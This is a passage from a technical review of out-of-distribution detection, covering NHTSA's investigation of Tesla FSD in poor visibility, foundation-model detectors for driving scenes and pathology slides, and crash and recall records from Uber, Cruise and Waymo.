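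The agency closed this stage on 18 March 2026 and moved to an engineering analysis, a more detailed investigation. By then it had identified nine crashes, still only one of them fatal. Seven came from mandatory crash reports or the media and two from Tesla. In the closing summary, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), investigators wrote that in the crashes they had reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings in which FSD missed the impaired view or warned too late. In each of these, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

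A late alert is nearly useless at high speed. At 100 km/h, a car one second from impact has only a third of the distance it needs to stop.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted its mandatory report on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. According to Tesla's own analysis, if the update had been installed, it might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, only three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. NHTSA's summary opening the engineering analysis (2026) shows that the agency is also concerned about the updated software. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, and NHTSA will examine six more recent incidents as part of it.

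The nine crashes, among millions of cars, show that the software can miss glare and dust with serious results, but they don't give a failure rate. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying all such crashes consistently, and NHTSA thinks this may have led to under-reporting. The evidence is also biased in the other direction, because an investigation that starts from crashes collects the warnings that failed and misses the cases where a driver got a timely warning and braked.

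### NHTSA's questions and Tesla's answers

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), many of which would be familiar to anyone who has evaluated an OOD detector. The agency asks for the thresholds of two versions of the software, the counts of true and false positives and negatives, and the number of training images with fog, glare or dust. It also asks how severe each condition must be before FSD hands over to the driver, and how much time passes between the first sign of trouble, its detection and the alert. Another question covers monthly mileage with FSD in use, which investigators would need to calculate a crash rate.

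The request defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear and that keep it from properly recognising objects or the path ahead. NHTSA notes that wipers and headlights may deal with ordinary rain and darkness, and that exposure compensation may deal with some light shining into the camera. This definition leaves out many of the images in ACDC. A monitor that fails to flag a third of real rain images may therefore be working correctly by NHTSA's standard, if the road was still visible in those images.

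Two of the questions concern false alarms. NHTSA asks Tesla to list changes since April 2023 that reduced needless braking in poor visibility, and whether they caused more missed detections. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying, but drivers are more likely to overlook it when FSD really is degraded. NHTSA thinks the circumstances of the nine crashes suggest that the drivers may not have known FSD was impaired.

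The agency has also asked for the tests and internal messages behind a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a system that relies on cameras.

Tesla has been much more confident in public than in its analysis of the nine crashes. On an earnings call in April 2025, it said that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the loss of performance caused by glare. The information request quotes two posts. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In the other, its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", in reply to someone who said that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A footnote on Tesla's website does state that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous.

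Much of what Tesla has told NHTSA is not public. Tesla asked for confidential treatment of its whole answer to one set of follow-up questions, so there is no public version (*Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025*, 2025). In December 2025, it asked for the same protection for material on 22 reported incidents (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2025). The true and false positive counts, which would allow a comparison with published detectors, could stay confidential for the same reason.

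Tesla's answers to the 24 questions were due on 12 August 2026. Tesla asked for six more weeks on eight of them, including those on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us" and the individual crashes, and NHTSA moved the deadline for those eight to 23 September (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The investigation was still under way in October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). Opening an engineering analysis does not mean NHTSA has found the software defective, and in its July request the agency still called the defect "alleged".

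## Whether foundation-model features detect more

The best weather monitors that Keser and colleagues tested use features from large pretrained networks rather than the network that drives the car. Some detectors for pathology slides do the same.

### A frozen encoder and a distance

The encoder is the part of a foundation model that turns an image into a list of numbers. Engineers leave its weights unchanged ("frozen"), run the familiar images through it once and store a summary of their features. Each new image goes through the same encoder, and its OOD score is its distance from that summary. In the simplest version that Keser and colleagues tried, the summary is the average feature vector $\mu$ of the familiar images, and the score is

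$$s(x)=-\frac{\phi(x)^{\top}\mu}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert\,\lVert\mu\rVert}$$

This is −1 if the new features point in the same direction as the average and 0 if the two are at right angles.

Some foundation models also let an engineer describe a familiar class in words. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, has one encoder for images and another for text, trained to give a photograph and its caption similar features. The engineer can therefore write "lung adenocarcinoma" and measure how far a new image's features are from the text's, without collecting any example images.

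In the experiment by Li, Lu and colleagues, a classifier of cats, trucks and aeroplanes had no features for telling a dog from a cat. The main argument for using a foundation model's features is that an encoder trained on broad data is less likely to have such gaps. This approach also needs no access to the model it monitors, which suits a carmaker that buys its perception network from a supplier. And because it requires no training on the familiar images, a handful of them may be enough.

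One argument against using foundation-model features is that they are general enough to also capture differences between hospitals, scanners and cameras. A large distance from the training data may mean only that the image came from a different source. The encoder also has no information about the task, so if two models classify the same slide and only one is wrong, the detector gives the same score for both.

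### Lost cargo, real and painted

Keser and colleagues compared four encoders. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images. DINO was trained on ImageNet without its labels, and DINOv2 was trained similarly on 142 million images. Grounding DINO was trained on images with labelled boxes and phrases.

The researchers summarised the features of the Cityscapes training images in five ways. Two use cosine similarity, with one averaging the similarity to every training image and the other measuring the similarity to the average of their features. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around most of the training features. The last two are the mixture of Gaussians and the normalizing flow from the weather tests.

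In the test for unknown objects, the unfamiliar images showed either real obstacles from Lost and Found or unusual objects that an image generator had painted into Cityscapes images. The familiar images were ordinary Cityscapes scenes. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar images that each monitor missed when it accepted 95% of the familiar ones, first for real obstacles and then for painted ones. It includes one version of each encoder.

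| Encoder | Average similarity | Similarity to average | One-class SVM | Mixture of Gaussians | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 24 / 54 | 27 / 54 | 24 / 54 | 23 / 53 | 37 / 43 |
| DINO | 49 / 64 | 59 / 64 | 56 / 70 | 45 / 59 | 59 / 65 |
| DINOv2 | 30 / 73 | 37 / 73 | 63 / 69 | 39 / 71 | 46 / 69 |
| Grounding DINO | 47 / 83 | 52 / 82 | 54 / 85 | 32 / 58 | 16 / 2 |

The paper's supplement lists several of the SVM figures under the mixture of Gaussians and vice versa, so those two columns may be swapped.

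Grounding DINO with a flow did far better than anything else, missing 16% of the real obstacles and 2% of the painted ones. With either cosine score, the same encoder missed about half of the real obstacles and more than 80% of the painted ones, so an encoder can contain useful information that a simple distance doesn't measure. But the flow made CLIP worse on real obstacles. A smaller version of Grounding DINO with a flow missed the same share of real obstacles as the larger one, but 20% of the painted ones.

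The older scores, computed from a driving network, performed much worse. On the real obstacles, the energy score missed 97% of the images, nearest neighbour 78% and GradNorm 43%. On the painted objects, all seven older scores missed at least 86%.

A fairer test of foundation models keeps the network's design the same and changes only its training data. Grounding DINO's encoder is a Swin transformer. With a flow, it missed 16% of the real obstacles and 2% of the painted ones, while a Swin transformer trained only on ImageNet's labelled photographs missed 44% and 53%. Keser and colleagues credit much of Grounding DINO's success to the Swin design, but this comparison suggests that its training mattered more.

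The foundation models' advantage was less consistent for weather. On dense synthetic fog, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet missed 25% of the images, while CLIP's ResNet-50 missed 53%. With Swin transformers, the foundation model missed none of the foggy images, compared with 35% for the ImageNet version.

The amount of training data doesn't explain the ranking either. DINOv2 was trained on 142 million images, including some from Cityscapes and ACDC, but it did worse than CLIP on both real and painted objects. Grounding DINO was trained to find and name separate objects, which is closer to what this test requires.

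### Whether the monitor noticed the obstacle

A summary of a whole image probably changes little when there is lost cargo on the road, because a 20 cm box at 25 metres covers only about one in 7,000 pixels of a two-megapixel image. The streets in Lost and Found also differ from those in Cityscapes, so a monitor could score well by detecting the unfamiliar street rather than the cargo.

The painted objects provide a partial check because they appear on ordinary Cityscapes streets. CLIP missed about a quarter of the real obstacles with most summaries, but about half of the painted ones. Keser and colleagues interpret this as a weakness with synthetic objects, but we would also expect it if some of CLIP's success on Lost and Found came from the streets rather than the obstacles.

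A different street can't explain Grounding DINO's 2%, but the encoder may have detected traces that the generator left in the image. Testing monitors on photographs of the Lost and Found streets without obstacles would help settle whether they detect the obstacles or the place. A monitor that flagged these photographs too would be detecting the place.

Pixel-level methods built on pretrained networks can show where an obstacle is, which a flag for the whole image can't do even when it is correct. Keser and colleagues present their monitor as a complement to those methods, because it makes one decision per image instead of risking a false alarm at each of thousands of pixels. On a data-centre graphics card, the larger Grounding DINO encoder processed 16 full-resolution images a second, and the CLIP encoder in the table processed 31.

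### Familiar things in the wrong place

Ronecker and colleagues used foundation-model features to locate anomalies within an image. DINOv2 divides each frame into 256 patches and computes 384 numbers for each. The researchers stored the patches of normal scenes from the CARLA simulator and compared every new patch with its closest match. For a new patch with features $e_j$ and stored patches with features $d_k$, the score is

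$$s_j=-\max_k\frac{e_j^{\top}d_k}{\lVert e_j\rVert\,\lVert d_k\rVert}$$

The formula printed in their paper takes the best match over the whole frame, which would classify a scene as normal if even one patch of road matched well. Since they also produce anomaly maps, they must have scored the patches separately.

The threshold comes from scoring each normal frame against the rest of the collection, leaving out frames from the same drive. Consecutive frames are so similar that including them would give almost every patch a near-perfect match. The threshold would then be too strict, and new normal scenes would constantly trigger false alarms.

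A second version works on whole objects. One model finds the objects, SAM 2 outlines them, and the software averages the patch features inside each outline. Both versions then discard very small flagged areas. The table gives the percentage of anomalies found, then the percentage of normal frames with a false alarm.

| Method | Truck carrying traffic lights | Stop sign on a billboard | Unfamiliar objects, such as robots |
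|---|---|---|---|
| Patches | 37 / 38 | 4 / 33 | 57 / 33 |
| Whole objects | 54 / 17 | 17 / 11 | 37 / 18 |
| GPT-4o | 30 / 6 | 12 / 3 | 62 / 8 |

The patch version was useful only for unfamiliar objects. On the billboards, its false alarms outnumbered the anomalies it found, possibly in part because a detection counted only if the marked region overlapped the anomaly by at least 30%. Ronecker and colleagues conclude that it responds mainly to visual novelty. Stop signs and billboards both occur in the normal scenes, so each part of the anomaly has a good match in the collection.

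Comparing whole objects helped with the traffic lights, but the method still compares them one at a time. The billboard scene is strange because of where the stop sign is, and a distance computed separately for each object captures little of that. The researchers suggest representing the scene as a network of related objects. They also found that the best threshold differed among the three kinds of anomaly, but a car would have to use one threshold for all of them.

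### One slide and one description per cancer

In pathology, Kahya and colleagues combine images and text in a detector called ZIO (Zero-Shot-Informed One-Shot). Their familiar classes are the two common types of lung cancer. For each class $c$, they encode several phrases such as "the pathology image shows lung adenocarcinoma" and average them into a text vector $t_c$. They encode a single example slide as an image vector $v_c$. ZIO mixes the two and rescales the result to length one:

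$$w_c=\frac{(1-\alpha)\,v_c+\alpha\,t_c}{\lVert(1-\alpha)\,v_c+\alpha\,t_c\rVert},\qquad s(x)=-\max_c z^{\top}w_c$$

Here $z$ is the feature vector of the new slide, also of length one. Kahya and colleagues set $\alpha=0.5$, which gives

$$z^{\top}w_c=\frac{z^{\top}v_c+z^{\top}t_c}{\lVert v_c+t_c\rVert}$$

A slide therefore looks most familiar when it resembles both the example and the description of the *same* cancer. Averaging the best match to any example with the best match to any description could pair one cancer's example with another's description. When the researchers tried that kind of averaging in a test with brain tumours, its AUROC was 0.828, compared with 0.887 for ZIO.

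ZIO has two versions. One uses TITAN, which encodes a whole slide as a single feature vector. The other uses CONCH, the patch encoder also used in TRUECAM, and averages the ten patches that best match each class. The CONCH version can therefore accept an unfamiliar slide if ten of its patches look enough like lung cancer.

For tumours of other organs, the whole-slide version had AUROCs from 0.94 to 0.99. Its errors didn't match the researchers' division into near-OOD and far-OOD. The researchers class colon cancer as near, because many colon cancers form glands as lung adenocarcinoma does, and cancer of the lining of the womb as far. On slides from one consortium, at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar slides, ZIO accepted 6% of the colon cancers and 38% of the womb cancers.

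The hardest tests used other lung conditions. ZIO reached AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.973 on two sets of benign findings, one of which contained conditions that can resemble cancer, such as inflammation and scarring. On 115 slides of rare lung cancers, including small-cell cancer, it reached 0.870. If the scores for common and rare cancers are normally distributed with the same spread, a detector with that AUROC that accepts 95% of the common cancers would also accept about half of the rare ones.

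### What the rival scores were missing

Kahya and colleagues gave 40 existing methods the same encoder features. For the lung tests, they list the five methods with the best average results. The highest AUROC among these five was 0.752 on the first benign set, 0.818 on the second and 0.797 on the rare cancers, so good features did not guarantee good detection.

The comparison has a weakness, though. The team trained a ResNet-18 on the encoder's features to classify the familiar cancers, then applied the rival scores to that network instead of directly to the features. A ResNet-18 is designed for photographs, so they had to treat each list of 768 numbers as an image one pixel high. The training may also have discarded information that didn't help to separate the familiar cancers, which is the problem that Li, Lu and colleagues described.

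Results on pancreatic cancer suggest that this step mattered. With one example slide per class and no text, distance in the encoder's features gave an average AUROC of 0.940. Mahalanobis, the best of the 15 other scores listed for that test, reached 0.911 with a ResNet trained on 1,293 slides. Adding text raised ZIO's average to 0.966. A Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour score computed directly from the frozen features would be a more informative comparison and wouldn't need a ResNet.

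Relying on one example per class also makes performance depend on which example is chosen. Kahya and colleagues tested 30 random choices of example slide. For pancreatic cancer, the share of unfamiliar slides accepted averaged 19%, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points between choices. A laboratory that picked one slide could do much better or worse than the average without knowing which.

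### Slides from the same consortium

The lung slides in the main test came from CPTAC, an American cancer research consortium. Many of the unfamiliar slides came from two other collections, TCGA and PLCO, so differences in staining or scanning could have helped ZIO detect them.

CPTAC also supplied slides of other cancers, which allows a partial check. If ZIO relied heavily on which collection a slide came from, it should do worse when familiar and unfamiliar slides both come from CPTAC. Each table cell gives the AUROC, then the percentage of unfamiliar slides accepted.

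| Unfamiliar tumour | Version of ZIO | CPTAC (same consortium) | TCGA | PLCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | whole slide | 0.951 / 25 | 0.955 / 23 | 0.957 / 27 |
| Colon | whole slide | 0.987 / 6 | 0.967 / 22 | 0.988 / 7 |
| Pancreas | whole slide | 0.966 / 19 | 0.972 / 17 | – |
| Brain (glioblastoma) | whole slide | 0.989 / 5 | 0.991 / 4 | – |
| Breast | patches | 0.866 / 53 | 0.901 / 44 | 0.964 / 16 |
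| Colon | patches | 0.812 / 80 | 0.917 / 43 | 0.963 / 19 |
| Pancreas | patches | 0.965 / 16 | 0.888 / 53 | – |
| Brain (glioblastoma) | patches | 0.994 / 2 | 0.987 / 6 | – |

With the whole-slide version, sharing a consortium made almost no difference, and colon cancer was hardest to detect in slides from TCGA. This is good evidence that ZIO responded to the tissue in these tests.

The patch version's results are less reassuring. It accepted 80% of the colon cancers from CPTAC but only 19% of those from PLCO, as it would if it relied on signs of which collection a slide came from. The breast results show the same pattern, but the pancreas results show the opposite. Using 50 example slides per class instead of one raised the AUROC for the CPTAC colon slides only from 0.812 to 0.850, so an unlucky choice of example isn't the main problem.

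The CPTAC consortium gathers tissue from several institutions, so its lung and colon slides may have come from different laboratories. Matching slides by laboratory and scanner would be a stricter test than matching them by consortium.

A second experiment took both familiar and unfamiliar slides from one archive, EBRAINS. The familiar classes were seven rare types of brain tumour. The whole-slide version had an AUROC of 0.970 for meningiomas and 0.926 for all 118 other tumour types together. It accepted 16% and 28% of these unfamiliar slides as familiar, respectively. The patch version had lower AUROCs of 0.887 and 0.749. Kahya and colleagues suggest that single patches show too little of the surrounding tissue to tell such tumours apart.

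The most important experiments, on benign lung and rare lung cancers, don't test whether the detector is recognizing the collection a slide came from. The familiar slides all came from TCGA, while the benign slides came from GTEx, a project on gene activity in human tissues, and the rare cancers came from PLCO. The rival methods' weak results suggest that the collection wasn't an obvious clue, but training the ResNet may have removed that clue from their features.

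PLCO includes 623 slides of the two common lung cancers that could serve as a control, but Kahya and colleagues report no test that scores them against the TCGA examples. ZIO's 0.870 on the rare PLCO cancers would be convincing if it accepted most of these slides. If it rejected many of them, part of that figure would reflect differences between the two collections, and a laboratory would get alarms on cancers its classifier is meant to handle.

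### Descriptions that ignore the camera

Text can make a detector less sensitive to which hospital an image came from, because captions mostly describe what the image shows. This is a drawback if the detector is supposed to notice a change of equipment. Ju, Zhou and colleagues tested changes in both image content and equipment in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models*, presented at the medical imaging conference MICCAI in 2025.

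Their baseline was Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), a leading text-based method. If $c_j$ is the cosine similarity between an image and the description of class $j$, the score is

$$s_{\text{MCM}}=-\max_j\frac{e^{c_j/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{c_i/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a scaling constant. This is the softmax again, so an image that fits every description worse by the same amount still gets the same score. ZIO uses the similarities themselves, which avoids this.

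The researchers used a different medical model for each of three kinds of image. For photographs of the retina, the familiar classes were healthy eyes and diabetic eye disease, the new diseases were glaucoma and macular degeneration, and images from a wide-angle camera served as the covariate shift. For chest X-rays, the new disease was COVID-19 pneumonia, and CT scans served as the covariate shift. For lung tissue, the new disease was squamous cell carcinoma, and colon tissue served as the covariate shift. Hong and colleagues would call the CT scans a contextual shift, so only the camera is an ordinary change of equipment.

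They also replaced the short class names with detailed prompts written by ChatGPT, which mention the organ, the type of image and typical signs of the disease. The AUROCs with short names, then with detailed prompts, were:

| Familiar images | New disease | Covariate shift | Everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 0.539 / 0.667 | 0.424 / 0.877 | 0.764 / 0.824 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.537 / 0.711 | 0.759 / 0.825 | 0.629 / 0.351 |
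| Lung tissue | 0.559 / 0.630 | 0.398 / 0.375 | 0.519 / 0.593 |

With short class names, MCM ranked wide-angle retina images and colon tissue as more familiar than the in-distribution images. That makes sense for a text-based method, since a wide-angle image of diabetic eye disease still fits the words "diabetic retinopathy". Ju and colleagues don't report how accurate the models were on the shifted images, so it is unclear which missed detections would have caused harm.

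All three models performed close to chance on new diseases when prompted with short names. Fine-tuning them on 50 familiar images per class and adding detailed prompts raised the AUROCs to only 0.70 to 0.78. The gains from detailed prompts may be somewhat overstated, because each set had at most 300 images and the number of prompt levels differed between the models. Detailed prompts also made the chest X-ray model more likely to accept everyday photographs.

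An experiment with ZIO supports this. Kahya and colleagues treated slides stained to mark particular proteins as familiar and brain slides with the standard purple and pink stain as unfamiliar. On the largest set, the whole-slide version of ZIO had an AUROC of 0.147 with text descriptions alone, far worse than guessing. Using one example slide per class instead raised it to almost 1, and using both gave 0.996. A developer who wants to detect changes in stain or camera should therefore include at least one real image in the summary.

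### Ten pathology encoders on new scanners

An image-based detector has the opposite problem if its encoder responds strongly to the scanner. Akebli and Della Mea (2026), in *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts*, measured how well ten frozen pathology encoders, including CONCH, generalize to unfamiliar hospitals and scanners. They trained a small classifier on each encoder's features and tested it with slides from all sources mixed, with one hospital held out at a time, and with one scanner held out at a time.

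The easier task was to separate tumour from benign tissue on 499 colorectal slides from four hospitals. Every encoder had an AUROC of at least 0.984 in all three tests, and changing the source never reduced it by more than one percentage point.

The harder task was to sort nearly 98,000 patches of breast tissue into four types. The F1 score, averaged over the four types, fell by 7 to 14 points at a new hospital and by 14 to 20 points on a new scanner. CONCH's score fell by 8 points at a new hospital and by 14 on a new scanner.

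The most serious errors concerned epithelium, the cell layers in which most breast cancers begin. The classifier sometimes mistook non-invasive epithelium for invasive, which can affect how doctors stage and treat the cancer. With the encoder Phikon-v2, it did so for 4% of the non-invasive epithelium when the sources were mixed, 24% at a new hospital and 30% on a new scanner. With Virchow2, the most robust encoder, the figures were 3%, 8% and 14%.

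The drop for new scanners is probably a little exaggerated. One of the seven scanners had no patches of invasive tissue, and the averages are consistent with its F1 score for that tissue type being counted as zero. This would account for two or three points of the 14-to-20-point drop. Accuracy, which doesn't have this problem, fell by 6 to 11 points on a new scanner and by 4 to 9 at a new hospital. The effects of scanner and hospital are hard to separate because most of the hospitals used scanners that no other hospital in the set had.

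When Akebli and Della Mea plotted the features of the breast patches, those from Phikon-v2 clustered by scanner, while those from Virchow2 were more mixed across scanners. A detector that measures distance in Phikon-v2's features would therefore probably flag many slides from a new scanner. Those alarms would be useful to a laboratory that looks for invasive breast cancer, but a nuisance to one that only separates colorectal tumours from benign tissue. The frozen encoder's features don't distinguish these two cases, so the laboratory would have to add a signal from its classifier, as Oh and colleagues did when they paired ViM with softmax.

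The study tested classification, not OOD detection, but its colorectal data would suit a direct test of a detector. At one hospital, two different scanners digitised the same 100 slides. Comparing a detector's scores for the two scans of each slide would measure the effect of the scanner with the tissue held constant.

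## Unusual scenes in crash and recall records

The road benchmarks count missed pixels and missed boxes, while crash and recall records show what a whole vehicle did in an unusual scene, where more than one step can go wrong. Perception finds and labels the objects around the car, prediction estimates where they will move, and planning sets the car's steering and braking. Most novelty detectors check only perception, so whether an alarm from one could have helped depends partly on which step failed.

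The cases below come mainly from American crash investigations and from safety recall reports, which manufacturers write themselves and must file with NHTSA.

### A pedestrian whose label kept changing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 72 km/h with one operator on board. Investigators from the NTSB, the US National Transportation Safety Board, used the car's data to reconstruct what its software computed:

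| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other (unknown object) | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the car's left |
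| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, collision imminent |

The changing labels led to a fatal error because of two rules in the software. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. It also assumed that anything labelled "other" was standing still. The sensors followed the woman for more than five seconds, but the software never combined her positions into a path across the road.

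The planning software then failed too. At 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding the woman would have required braking harder than the system's limit of 7 m/s². In such emergencies the software held back the brakes for one second, a delay Uber had added to guard against false alarms. After that second, the software could no longer prevent the crash, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. It began to slow the car gently and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, grabbed the wheel too late, and the car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

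The software had in effect flagged an unknown object 5.2 seconds before impact, which was early enough to stop. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver could have stopped by braking about two seconds before impact. Even within the system's own braking limits, stopping would have taken about 42 metres, which the car covered in 2.1 seconds. But the software treated unknown objects as stationary, so the flag made its prediction worse, and a better novelty detector connected to the same rules would not have saved her.

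An alarm that slowed the car whenever a label kept changing could have worked, but it would have risked false alarms, which worried Uber. Uber's test cars had travelled this route about 50,000 times, so one false alarm per hundred trips would have made them brake needlessly 500 times.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake at once in an emergency. In Uber's own simulation, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash. The company also stopped disabling Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking. According to Volvo's simulations, that system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. None of these changes added a novelty detector. The scene was also not very unusual, since Uber's operators told investigators that they occasionally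 met pedestrians crossing between junctions.

### A collision mistaken for a side impact

The crash that led Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, to suspend its driverless taxis was much stranger. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath.

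In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), Cruise explains that its software misclassified the impact as a side collision. The car is designed to stay where it is after some collisions and pull out of traffic after others. Because of the misclassification, it started to pull out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs a longer sequence from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The Cruise car's software tracked the pedestrian as she crossed in front of the car and stopped in the Nissan's lane. At 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, the software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but it did not account for that possibility. The Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. The Cruise software dropped her track at 2.0 seconds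 and then recognised her only intermittently. She entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, about 6.6 metres ahead of it. Braking at that moment would have avoided hitting her, but the car did not command braking until half a second later.

The car stopped 1.78 seconds after impact and started moving again a twentieth of a second later. It dragged the woman about six metres at up to 12 km/h. It stopped again because her body made a wheel slip and the software detected that the car wasn't moving properly. If the software hadn't detected this, the car might have dragged her up to 30 metres.

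Accounts differ on what the car perceived. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Exponent, the engineering firm that conducted one of the two investigations, found that the car had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan. That can be true only of the time before the software lost track of her. Outsiders can't easily settle the details because, as Stanford CIS (2024) points out, the public version of Exponent's analysis is heavily redacted.

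All three steps failed. Prediction did not account for the first collision, perception lost track of the pedestrian and misclassified the second collision, and planning moved the car before anyone had checked. An alarm could have helped at two moments. The first was when the Nissan struck the pedestrian. The Cruise car was then about 23 metres from where it later hit her, and hard braking from its speed takes about five metres. A detector would have had a second or two to flag a person being hit in the next lane as a reason to stop.

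The second moment was easier because the car had already stopped after the collision, and an alarm that kept it still would only have blocked some traffic. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, and Koopman quotes their account of seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the hood. By then the car was already pulling over. A rule that a car never moves after hitting something until a person has looked would have worked as well as a novelty detector, without needing a threshold.

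According to Cruise, the update to its collision software would have kept the car stationary. The recall covered 950 vehicles. It addressed only this part of the software, not the late braking or the car's acceleration from about 9 to 22 km/h while the pedestrian was still crossing its lane. NHTSA had also found two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on pedestrians in crosswalks.

### Familiar vehicles that moved strangely

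In two other cases, which led to three collisions, the software detected the vehicle ahead but predicted its motion wrongly. On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A driverless Waymo car approached from behind and hit the pickup at low relative speed. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was injured, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). Waymo (2024) says its software predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly because of a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the tow truck and the pickup.

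In the other case, a Cruise car hit an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car first detected both halves of the bus, which then pulled out until its rear half hid its front half. The software predicted that the rear would follow the hidden front, which it treated as still moving forward. When the bus slowed down, the car braked too late.

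A detector of unfamiliar objects might have stayed silent in both cases, because pickups, tow trucks and buses are all common. Ronecker and colleagues' detectors had the same difficulty with a stop sign on a billboard. A more promising signal is the error of the car's own predictions. If $x(t)$ is a vehicle's position now and $\hat x(t)$ is where the software expected it a moment ago, the car can monitor

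$$e(t)=\lVert x(t)-\hat x(t)\rVert$$

Ordinary drivers also do unexpected things, so a single large error means little. But the pickup stayed at its odd angle for minutes, and if the errors also persisted, the first car might have had time to slow down. The error for the bus would have appeared only once the bus began to brake, leaving much less time.

The second collision with the pickup could have been avoided without a novelty detector if the first had triggered a warning to other cars nearby. Waymo began installing a software fix nine days later and finished in January 2024. Cruise updated its cars two days after the bus collision.

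### Chains, gates and a utility pole

Between December 2022 and December 2024, Waymo cars had at least 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA had cited seven of them when it questioned the company, and Waymo reported nine more. None caused an injury. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributes the collisions to how its software detected the barriers (perception) or responded to them (planning), but does not say how many belong to each group.

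If the software failed to detect the chain, an image-based alarm might have had little visual information to use. With the camera assumed earlier for small obstacles, a chain one centimetre thick appears about two pixels thick at 10 metres and less than one pixel thick at 25. If the software detected the chain but ignored it, an alarm could have helped only by overriding that decision. Waymo says its November 2024 update made such collisions much less likely.

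The company gives more detail about a May 2024 crash in which one of its cars hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the recall covers situations in which the perception system gives a pole a low "damage score" and the map shows no hard edge between the pole and the drivable surface. A car could then treat a solid pole as harmless. Taha and colleagues' simulated detector had the opposite weakness, because it would classify a shopping bag as harmful if the bag lay in the danger zone. A utility pole is not a novel object, and the remedy changed how the software responds to poles and corrected the map.

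### School buses that the cars had recognised

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and extending its stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars that had stopped or were stopping for such buses set off again too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software release of 20 August that changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. A separate function keeps the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as blocking the bus and made it drive on.

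Perception had worked at least well enough for the car to begin yielding. The fault lay in prediction and in a planning rule that prioritised clearing the way over staying put. A novelty detector would probably not have flagged the bus, because the software already had a special rule for it. The software had changed, so comparing the cars' behaviour before and after the release would have been more useful. Waymo found the cause by analysing an increase in such events, but not until October, several weeks after the release had reached most of the fleet.

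Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and recalled 3,067 vehicles. It counted 12 police citations linked to the fault and no collisions. *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* (Transport Topics) reports that the Austin school district had recorded 19 incidents, five of them after a letter from Waymo dated 5 November. Some of those five may have involved cars that did not yet have the fix, but The Washington Times (2025) reports that school officials pointed to at least three incidents after Waymo had finished installing it.

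NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident on 12 January 2026 that had a different cause. An empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car then sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

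The car did nearly what supporters of novelty detection want. It stopped, signalled that it was unsure and left the decision to a person, who made the wrong one. Sinha and colleagues argue for designing the monitor and the fallback together, and their argument applies here because a better alarm would only have led to the same question.

### Floods and roadworks in 2026

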